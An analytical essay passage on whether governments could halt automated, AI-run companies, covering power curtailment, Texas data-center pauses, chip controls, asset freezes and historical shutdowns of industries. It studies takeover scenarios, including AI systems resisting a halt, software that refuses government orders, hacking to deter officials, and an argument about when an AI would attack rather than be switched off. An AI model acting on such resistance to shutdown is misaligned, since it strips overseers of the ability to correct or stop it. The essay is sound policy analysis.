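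In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a data center beside a wind farm on condition that it could stop drawing power within 30 minutes, without compensation. The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the commission treated this as a commercial risk they had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

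Cutting power within half an hour is fast enough for any halt. But the Texan rules exist to protect other customers during a power shortage, and a legislature would have to add new grounds before officials could use them against a company that people no longer directed. Many data centers also have backup generators with fuel for a day or more, so officials would have to stop fuel deliveries as well.

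### The pause in Texas

In 2025 and 2026 governments mostly used the slower method of halting approvals of new data centers. In a letter of August 3, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data center applying to join the Texas grid and barred further approvals until it was complete. Applicants had asked for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. Some developers had ignored an official survey of their water and electricity use.

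The same day, ERCOT stopped studying the first batch of large projects and stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply in the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that ran entirely on their own power.

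The permit pause ended on November 16, before the audit was complete. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern (2026), *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. The grid pause lasted longer, and on November 28 there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it.

The episode is good evidence against the idea that officials are too slow. Governor Abbott stopped a rich industry's new connections within a day and without a new law. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, and Abbott had demanded that they disclose who owned and controlled them. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let the public see their answers.

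The pause is weaker evidence that officials could stop an industry already at work, because it applied only to projects that were not yet running. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that developers had 25 gigawatts of projects under construction in Texas. Those projects could draw power equal to more than a quarter of the grid's record demand.

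Texas voters did not punish strictness either. In November, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a tougher freeze. She said the state needed to stop until it had laws to protect its residents, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). She takes office on January 19, 2027.

### Other moratoria

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban new data centers for a year. Three Indiana counties also suspended them that year. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reported bills for temporary bans in at least 11 state legislatures by March 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

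New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centers in July. For a year, the state will not issue discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more unless the application was already complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a 20-megawatt threshold, that was on its way to Hochul in early December. Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze in April.

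Smaller governments were easier to deter. Hood County, Texas, rejected a ban after a state senator threatened legal action, and nearby Hill County reversed one after a developer threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. Digital Realty, which runs data centers, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment out of the state.

All these governments acted mainly because of electricity bills, water, noise and land. Their residents could see the harm and knew which building was causing it. A loss of human control over companies would not give them a building to protest against. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop construction until Congress protects the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Congress has not passed the bill.

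### Companies with their own power stations

A company that generates its own electricity doesn't need the grid operator's permission. Chevron has a 20-year deal to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a gas-fired plant in West Texas, starting in 2028. Kern points out that the project could proceed during Abbott's pause because it needs no grid connection. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the data firm Cleanview, counted 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. Only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, and 60% of the planned capacity had not gone beyond announcements or early plans.

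A gas plant depends on a pipeline that has to cross someone's land. Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico for OpenAI and Oracle, planned to generate 2.45 gigawatts on site. The state's land commissioner twice refused to let 0.6 miles of its pipeline cross state land, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*. But the federal government approved 16 miles across public land after a 14-day environmental review, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. In August the state's supreme court paused a hearing on the project's air permit and an emergency permit for a well. A government could hold up an off-grid plant for months by controlling its fuel, land or water. Closing a valve on the pipeline would stop a running plant much faster, unless it had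 fuel stored on site.

Solar panels and batteries would free a company from fuel suppliers, but they take up a lot of land. A data center that uses 1 gigawatt around the clock would need about 4 gigawatts of panels, assuming the panels average a quarter of their maximum output. At roughly 6 acres per megawatt, they would cover 24,000 acres, or more than 37 square miles. Such a site would be impossible to hide and very hard to guard.

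Elon Musk responded to the Texas election by calling data centers in space an attractive alternative, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). Satellites get constant sunlight, and no county can refuse them a permit. But governments can stop a company from replacing failed satellites as long as launch sites are on the ground.

### Chips

Automated companies also depend on a few chip suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI processors need. The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore cut off almost all of the world's supply of advanced chips if they agreed to.

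Governments have used chip controls more narrowly, against China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them since October 2022, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there. The restrictions have hurt Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the ban on chips was.

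American export controls have not stopped China from getting advanced chips. By 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was using older machines to make fairly advanced processors for Huawei. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The American government has also wavered on the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

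A ban on new chips would do little at first, because existing chips would keep working. While training a model in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 processors and traced about half of them to the processors or their memory. Even if each of those faults had ruined a processor, only about 8% would fail in a year, and half would still work after eight years. Companies usually replace chips sooner, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. But a company with old chips falls behind only if its rivals can still buy new ones, so a ban covering every automated company would leave none of them behind the others.

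Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a faster mechanism in 2024, in which chips would need regularly renewed digital licenses to keep working. A government could then halt a company within weeks by refusing to renew its licenses. The mechanism would have to be built into the chips before companies bought them and resist tampering by owners who kept the chips in their own buildings.

### When the web could make its own

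To escape a chip ban, a production web would have to make its own chips. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing a factory in Arizona in May 2020 to starting mass production there in late 2024, even though it is the world's leading chipmaker and could buy its machines from others. An EUV lithography machine has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and China has worked for years to make one of its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype that had not yet made a working chip, and that the government hoped for working chips by 2028.

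If half of the web's chips still worked eight years after a ban, and a new chip factory took four or five years to build, the web could probably outlast the ban if it already had the chipmaking machines. It would have much more trouble if it had to reinvent them. Critch's "precision manufacturing" companies would make it easy to replace the chips, but he simply assumes that these companies exist.

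More plausibly, the web would not have to reinvent anything, because TSMC and ASML would automate themselves for the same competitive reasons as everyone else. The web would then include the companies that were supposed to be able to stop it. But their factories would still be in Taiwan, Arizona and the Netherlands, so a few governments could stop chip production for everybody until other companies had built factories elsewhere. The difficulty would be political, since those governments would be cutting off their own economies and some of their largest taxpayers.

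### Bank accounts, charters and land

Ownership depends on other people's cooperation. A company has $10 million in the bank only because the bank will pay it out on request, and it owns a steel mill only because a registry lists it as the owner and the police will remove anyone who tries to seize the mill. Courts and treasuries can withdraw this cooperation much faster than a chip ban takes effect.

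In April 2018 the US Treasury froze the American assets of Rusal, a Russian aluminum producer, because of its links to Oleg Deripaska, and barred Americans from dealing with it. Banks and traders in other countries cut their ties within days. Aluminum prices rose by more than a quarter in two weeks, and the Treasury postponed its deadlines. It lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Deripaska gave up majority control of Rusal's parent company. Without force, the Treasury had changed who controlled a company that much of the world depended on, but the price rise made it retreat from its original terms, as the seventh premise would predict.

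Freezing an account works because a bank checks the customer's name and refuses the payment. If a private currency has no bank, nobody can refuse. The US Treasury ran into this problem in August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. Parts of the service were programs that nobody could alter or remove from the public network they ran on. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that nobody could own these programs, so the Treasury couldn't block them as property under the law it had used. The Treasury withdrew the sanctions in March 2025.

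Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked digital currency, can freeze its customers' coins and has done so for the police. Switching to a private currency therefore protects AI-run companies only if nobody controls the currency and their suppliers will accept it. Scott Alexander's steel and robot companies could swap steel for robots without using any currency.

A government can also dissolve a company, and Delaware's draft law would let an official immediately dissolve its AI-run companies. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence but leaves its physical facilities intact. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust through which its owners ran their oil businesses. By 1899 the owners had regrouped under a New Jersey company and still had their refineries. For dissolution to halt a company, someone has to take over its facilities and keep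 any essential services running.

Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. A court therefore has somebody it can order to act. But this can offer very little protection. A British government review in 1998 estimated that the roughly 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held 15,000 directorships, and that three residents each held more than 1,500. None of those three could have known what their companies were doing. Requiring human directors would help people halt AI-run companies only if the law also limited how many companies one person could serve and gave directors real power over the software.

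### Whether AI should own property

Some U.S. states have tried to prevent AI from owning anything by denying it legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further and bar AI systems from holding property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Legislators in several other states have proposed similar bills.

Personhood laws alone would not affect a production web, because people own the companies, the companies own the plants, and the software doesn't need to own anything. Ohio's ban on AI managers would matter much more, though a company could comply by giving a person the title of manager and letting software make the decisions.

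Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars behind the A-corp proposal, argue that letting AI hold property would make people safer. Their 2024 paper reasons that if people can switch off an AI system or take its earnings whenever they like, the system may do better to attack first. Suppose attacking gives it an even chance of winning 100 or nothing, and so is worth 50 on average. The system attacks if people will probably take its earnings and cooperating is worth only 20, but it cooperates if the law protects earnings worth 60.

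The same protection makes a halt harder. If the system sees a one in four chance that a halt will take everything, cooperating is worth only 45, and resisting is again the better choice. A government could reduce this problem by paying compensation or by setting in advance the grounds for seizing property. Salib and Goldstein's argument also assumes an AI with goals of its own that it would fight for, but in some versions of the story the AI is obedient software.

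The state can also threaten to take away an AI's property. The A-corp proposal relies on this threat, which works only as long as the state can seize the AI's computers.

### Who would command the guards

Companies today rely mainly on the state to defend them. When Carnegie's steel company tried to land about 300 hired guards at its Homestead mill in Pennsylvania in 1892, striking workers defeated them, and the company regained the mill only after the governor sent more than 8,000 soldiers. A government that ordered a halt would begin by withdrawing this protection, so AI-run companies would need another force to resist.

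| Who would fight for the companies | What the story has to assume |
|---|---|
| Human guards | People would fire on the police to protect a company that employs hardly anyone else |
| Armed machines that the companies own | The companies armed themselves while governments could still have stopped them |
| The government's own automated forces | The software refuses orders, or its suppliers can disable it |
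| People who depend on the companies | The halt threatens their food or income |
| Another country | It values the companies' output enough to risk a war |

Private armies owned by the companies are an extra assumption, because the earlier premises explain why companies spread and why people need them, but not why the companies would arm themselves. Competition would discourage this, since a steel company that bought weapons would have higher costs than one that relied on the police. Governments would also notice a large purchase of weapons and have strong reasons to forbid it, even if they tolerate automated steelmaking.

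The government's own forces are a more plausible route than private soldiers. If rivalry between countries pushes governments to automate their armies, they will probably buy the software and machines from the same network of companies. If that software did not serve the government faithfully, the army might be unable to act against its suppliers. This version of the eighth premise follows from earlier premises, but it depends heavily on the second, that the AI fails to serve people.

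Companies have commanded large armies before. The East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament passed a law transferring the company's territories and troops to the Crown. The company's directors in London did not fight, because they were British subjects whose property and safety depended on the British state. Software that ran a company might have no such reason to obey, and the company's human directors might have no way to make it obey.

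Hacking is a more credible weapon for these companies than guns. AI agents broke into several organizations in 2026 without anyone ordering them to, and a company that could disable a city's payments or water supply might deter a government without soldiers. Companies would already have the computers for this and could learn the skills while testing their own security.

A government could stop "pervasive" facilities without occupying each one if they all depended on a few data centers. If a country had 50,000 automated plants and needed 10 officers to occupy each around the clock, it would need 500,000 officers, more than most countries have. If software in 200 data centers controlled the plants, the government could instead occupy those with 100 officers each, or 20,000 in all. Companies could guard against this by putting computers in every plant, and might do so anyway to avoid outages.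 Officials would then have to cut the power to each plant or find a command that all of them would accept.

In the civil war in version 1c, the government would also be fighting the people who depend on the companies. Such a war could happen even if the companies had no weapons, as long as many people expected to starve if the government succeeded. A government with food stocks and a credible plan to keep the plants running would face far fewer opponents.

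## Profitable industries that societies have shut down, and some they have not

Governments have shut down large, profitable industries even though owners resisted, customers relied on them and foreign rivals stood to gain. These cases test seven of the eight premises together. Only the second premise, that the companies' own AI gives no warning, has no historical counterpart.

### Britain and slavery

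Britain gave up the slave trade while the trade was thriving. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, calculate that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and the West Indian crop was worth about 4% of Britain's national income.

Quakers began mass agitation against the slave trade with a pamphlet in 1783, and in 1791–92 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Abolition bills still failed eleven times in the 15 years to 1805, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The West India interest, a lobby of planters, merchants and shippers, had only 20 to 36 committed members in the House of Commons, but it won with the votes of other conservatives, who feared any reform during the wars with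 revolutionary France. Kaufmann and Pape think these conservatives eventually accepted abolition because it made them look responsive to the public and threatened them less than electoral reform did.

Rivalry between countries is an obstacle in the production web stories, but it once helped the abolitionists. An 1806 act stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, on the argument that this would hurt competing sugar growers. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* says the act destroyed at least two thirds of the British slave trade, which few of the trade's supporters in Parliament had foreseen. The full ban passed the Commons the next year by 283 votes to 16.

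More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies in the 1820s. *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020) describes a lobby that came close to the "won over" kind of capture. Its members included a government chief whip and a former governor of the Bank of England. The planters themselves wrote the measures for milder treatment of slaves in Trinidad that the government announced in 1824. Two events broke the lobby's power. About 60,000 enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, which convinced ministers that keeping slavery could mean civil war. Then the electoral reform of 1832 abolished many of the tiny constituencies that the lobby's allies represented.

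Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833 and paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending (HM Treasury, 2018). The government borrowed £15 million of it, according to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022). A University College London project has documented awards to 46,000 owners, according to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The more than 800,000 freed people received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former masters without pay until Parliament ended that arrangement early, in 1838.

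Britain then suffered the losses that the first and sixth premises predict. Slavers switched to other flags, and ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade from 1811 to 1850. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years, mostly in trade, and some 5,000 British lives. The compensation was only a twentieth of the economic cost. The estimate may be too high if merchants put their ships and money to good use elsewhere, but the loss was large by any estimate.

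Yet Britain did not reverse the halt. Its navy kept patrolling for slave ships, and in 1850 the Commons defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron. The economists Gwee and Tan found that members' principles explained such votes better than economic interest did, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Under British pressure, Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 and Cuba in 1867. Britain could withstand losing ground to its rivals for decades because it was rich and had the strongest navy. A small country that tried the same would probably have had no effect beyond its own ports.

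### The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts how DuPont paid for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

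Consumers and regulators drove CFCs out of most American aerosols, but most European governments did not follow. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

DuPont also dropped its research into substitutes. Its later chairman, Richard Heckert, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". No company could afford to sell the safer product while its competitors sold the cheaper one, which is almost exactly the first premise, with a cleaner chemical in place of human review.

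British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and the company publicly supported an international limit. It also expected to profit from a limit, because ordinary CFCs had earned little for years, the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and DuPont had a head start in making them. Buyers would hardly notice the increase, because CFCs were a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%.

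The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production over about a decade. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, thinks the events that followed mattered more. Thirteen producers pooled their safety tests of substitutes while racing one another to sell them. In 1988 observers expected no commercial production of the main new coolant before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Governments tightened the treaty as substitutes appeared, and rich countries stopped producing CFCs for almost all uses by 1996. According to Falkner, governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the companies largely decided how fast the world could phase out CFCs. Some of the replacements they chose still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, or warmed the climate.

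The treaty dealt with foreign competition in two ways. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside, or sell to them. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. China and India joined after the fund was set up. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

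### Lead in gasoline

General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The Ethyl Corporation, which the two companies owned, suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then studied 252 people for a few months and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed, and for about forty years Ethyl and its allies paid for most of the research on whether the lead harmed the public. This was a form of regulatory capture in which regulators depended on the industry for information.

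The halt to leaded gasoline began instead with the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which forced carmakers to cut exhaust fumes. They chose catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors, which had sold its share in Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel for its own cars. Refiners could raise the quality of gasoline by other means for a cent or so a gallon. Ethyl sued to block limits on lead and lost in 1976. The government cut the permitted amount by more than 90% in 1985–86 and banned leaded gasoline for cars from 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

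Other countries took longer to stop using leaded gasoline. Innospec, one of the last makers of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### China in 2021

That same month the Chinese government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. The industry was worth roughly $100 billion a year and employed millions. Within months the education ministry reported that more than 90% of some 124,000 tutoring centers had closed or changed their business. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. Owners got no compensation, and foreign shareholders lost large sums. Some tutoring continued, though, because families who could pay hired tutors privately, often at higher prices.

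Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match to an economy of AI-run companies, because computers do the work and need few people to run them. Miners run machines that compete to process payments and earn new coins. China hosted about two thirds of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2020. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, provinces cut off the miners' electricity, and by July researchers at Cambridge University could detect no mining in China.

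The network as a whole lost about half its computing power, then recovered within about six months as owners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By September, roughly a fifth of the world's mining also appeared to be back in China, in secret. Controlling electricity worked at once, as it would against a data center. But the national halt displaced the industry instead of ending it, and some owners who kept their machines in China found other ways to power them.

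### Halts that were partial, or that failed

Critch and Russell cite tobacco and fossil fuels as industries that have interfered with regulators. Tobacco companies began an organized campaign within four years of the 1950 studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. They set up a research body to keep the link in doubt, and in 2006 a US federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for half a century. Taxes, lawsuits, smoking bans and advertising rules have still cut US cigarette sales by about three quarters since their 1981 peak, but no large country has shut the industry down. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have barred anyone born after 2008 from ever buying cigarettes, but a new government that had counted on tobacco revenue to help pay for tax cuts repealed it in 2024. In China, the tobacco regulator is nearly the same body as the state-owned cigarette company, the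 world's largest.

Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and emissions from them have risen by more than 60% since 1990. American oil, coal and car companies paid for lobbying that questioned climate science through the 1990s. Lobbying only partly explains why fossil fuel use has continued, because nearly everyone depends on these fuels and exporting countries rely on the income. Governments have managed to phase out a fossil fuel where a substitute was ready. Coal generated about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after September 30, 2024, when the last coal power station closed. Gas and wind replaced it, and the mines by then employed so few people that hardly anyone fought to keep them.

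Prohibition shows that a campaign to shut down an industry can win politically and still fail. Americans had campaigned against drink since the 1820s, and the Anti-Saloon League overcame the brewers and distillers to win a constitutional ban that took effect in January 1920. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60 or 70%. Drinkers could buy from smugglers or brew at home, and a few thousand federal agents could not stop them all. Alcohol taxes had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue before the income tax began in 1913. When income tax receipts collapsed in the Depression, the government needed that money again, and the states ratified repeal in December 1933.

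### The cases compared

The starting dates in the table are a matter of judgment, because somebody usually objected earlier.

| Industry | Size | Lobby | Who depended on it | Substitute | Foreign competition | From first alarm to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade and colonial slavery | Sugar worth 4% of national income | 20–36 committed MPs, plus allies | Planters, shippers, sugar buyers | Paid labor, at higher cost | Other countries took over the trade | 1783 to 1807 (trade) and 1838 (slavery): 24 and 55 years |
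| CFCs | About 1 million tonnes a year | Producers and users together, until 1986 | Owners of refrigerators, air conditioners and foam plants | Yes, at 5–10 times the price | Strong at first, then limited by treaty | 1974 to 1996 in rich countries: 22 years |
| Leaded gasoline (United States) | More than 200,000 tons of lead a year around 1970 | Ethyl and other additive makers | Refiners, owners of older cars | Yes, for about a cent a gallon | Little | 1924 to 1986: 62 years |
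| For-profit tutoring in China | About $100 billion a year | Weak | Parents, millions of tutors | Schools, private tutors | Little | 2018 to 2021: 3 years |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Two thirds of the world total | Weak | Some power producers | None needed | Miners moved abroad | 2019 to 2021: 2 years, partly undone |
| Alcohol in the United States | A third of federal revenue before 1913 | Strong, but beaten | Drinkers, saloons, the Treasury | None that drinkers accepted | Smuggling | 1826 to 1920: 94 years, reversed after 14 |
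| Tobacco | More than a billion users | Very strong | Smokers, farmers, treasuries | Nicotine patches, e-cigarettes | Companies grew abroad as sales fell at home | Since 1950: none in 76 years |
| Fossil fuels | Four fifths of the world's energy | Very strong | Nearly everyone | Partial, improving | Exporters gain when others stop | Since 1988: none in 38 years |

The democracies in the table took at least two decades to get from alarm to halt. If the alarm about the production web dates from 2021, when Critch published the story, a halt as quick as the one on CFCs would come in 2043, after the 2030s, when he expects extinction to become unavoidable. However, most of the delay was in getting started. The CFC treaty came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and rich countries ended production nine years after that. China's government moved fastest, but it had no independent courts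 or opposition parties to slow it down, so its speed is poor evidence about what an elected government could do.

These cases count against the fourth premise. Nobody could trace a skin cancer to one company's CFCs, or a child's lead poisoning to one tank of gasoline, and governments regulated the products without settling who was to blame. The third premise is also weakened, since Britain abolished its slave trade near the peak of the sugar boom. But campaigners against the slave trade could describe a ship and the people in its hold, while campaigners against a slow loss of control over companies would have much less to show.

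### What AI-run companies would have in common with these industries

The substitute for an automated company is one overseen by humans. If review adds about 3% to costs, as in an earlier example, this substitute resembles the new coolants, which were slightly more expensive and which nobody could sell until a rule made everybody switch. It is even easier to supply, because an automated company could hire reviewers without inventing anything. But this holds only while enough people understand the work, and managers' skills, unlike a chemical formula, are lost if nobody trains replacements.

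Automated companies could number in the thousands, more like China's tutoring centers than the CFC makers, but they would all rely on a handful of chip suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that countries can monitor AI chips largely because advanced chipmaking is complex and centralized, and it would ban research into making chips that nobody can track. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, builds on the same idea. All large clusters of chips would move into monitored data centers. Existing models could keep running there, on the view that they are not catastrophically dangerous, so a production web that used them could keep running too.

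Violations would be harder to detect than with CFCs, because instruments can find a banned gas in the air, but nothing in a steel beam shows whether a person approved its sale. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem. They banned imports of goods containing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because a circuit board cleaned with the chemical looks like any other. Barnett and Scher similarly note that AI equipment has many harmless uses and that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous work from benign.

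Trade penalties against countries that host AI-run companies should work at least as well as those in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, provided large markets join. Britain had no such penalties to use against the slave economies, and in 1846 it even gave up the duties that had favored sugar from its own colonies. Without such penalties, cryptocurrency miners have quickly moved their machines to other countries.

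Compensation could weaken resistance to a halt, but the payments would be larger than any yet tried. Britain's 1833 payment to slave owners equaled about 40 percent of the government's annual spending and covered less than half of the assessed value of their claims. The same share of US federal spending today would be nearly $3 trillion, or about an eighth of the value of seven technology companies that were together worth more than $20 trillion at the end of 2025. A halt that let owners keep their companies but required human review would take far less from them, so the payment could be smaller.

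AI-run companies would have no staff to protest or leak documents, and people inside the industries contributed a lot to past shutdowns. Sailors told the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson what happened on slave ships, sick workers first drew attention to the lead additive, and the rebellion in Jamaica did more to end slavery than years of speeches. But AI-run companies would also have no workers whose jobs politicians had to defend, and protecting jobs was one of the best arguments for keeping coal.

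The eighth premise has one clear precedent, in the United States. In 1860 American slaveholders owned about four million people, worth more on paper than the country's railroads and factories combined. They controlled the governments of the southern states, and when they expected the federal government to restrict slavery, they seceded and raised an army. In 1862 President Lincoln offered federal money for gradual emancipation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, and none accepted. More than 600,000 soldiers died before slavery ended. The slaveholders could fight because they already had legislatures, militias and territory. The British planters, who lived mostly in England and relied on British troops to protect their estates, accepted compensation. By this comparison, the best time to halt automated companies is before they control any government.

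### Technologies that nobody built

Some researchers look for restraint before an industry exists. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies that governments considered and gave up, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. He argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get little mention, and because observers later assume they would never have worked. Governments sometimes stopped out of concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, and sometimes because of cost or disputes between departments.

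According to Maas, restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He finds the first two conditions absent or weak for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since he wrote, judging by polls from 2026.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three technologies that societies have held back despite large benefits: nuclear power, the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (here, spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet). Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. The study attributes this restraint to social norms, especially when regulations back them, and to the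 incentives of regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Restraint also made nuclear power less competitive, since building fewer plants left fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

AI Impacts' main reason for doubt is that nobody could easily collect the benefits of a cooler planet, whereas the owners of an automated steel company collect its profits every quarter. AI Impacts also notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so holding back most of them removes most of the danger, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the world. The production web is more like nuclear power in this respect, because its danger grows with the number of companies, so incomplete restraint would still help.

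In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two lessons that researchers have drawn from the early history of nuclear weapons: rivals will not regard a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair, and a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most fail. The Montreal Protocol addressed the problem of fairness by giving poorer countries extra time and money.

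### How far the comparison reaches

The table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because its cases were hand-picked and a different selection would change the count. It also leaves out the many dangerous products that governments banned before anyone got rich from them.

Size is the more serious limit on these comparisons. The largest industry that a government successfully halted was worth a few percent of national income. Fossil fuels are the only case that reaches into every household and business, and governments have not halted them after 38 years, despite ample warning and improving substitutes. A mature production web would resemble fossil fuels far more than CFCs, though an early one confined to a few sectors could still resemble CFCs.

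Past industries could act only through people, who can grow ashamed, fall ill or change their minds. In 1806 the voters of Liverpool, the center of the slave trade, replaced a member of Parliament who had long defended it with one who favored abolition. Software tuned for business results may never do anything like that. But DuPont backed a limit on its own product for business reasons, once it expected regulation anyway and saw more money in the alternative. Software that pursued profit could make the same calculation if people had first made regulation likely and left a profitable alternative open.
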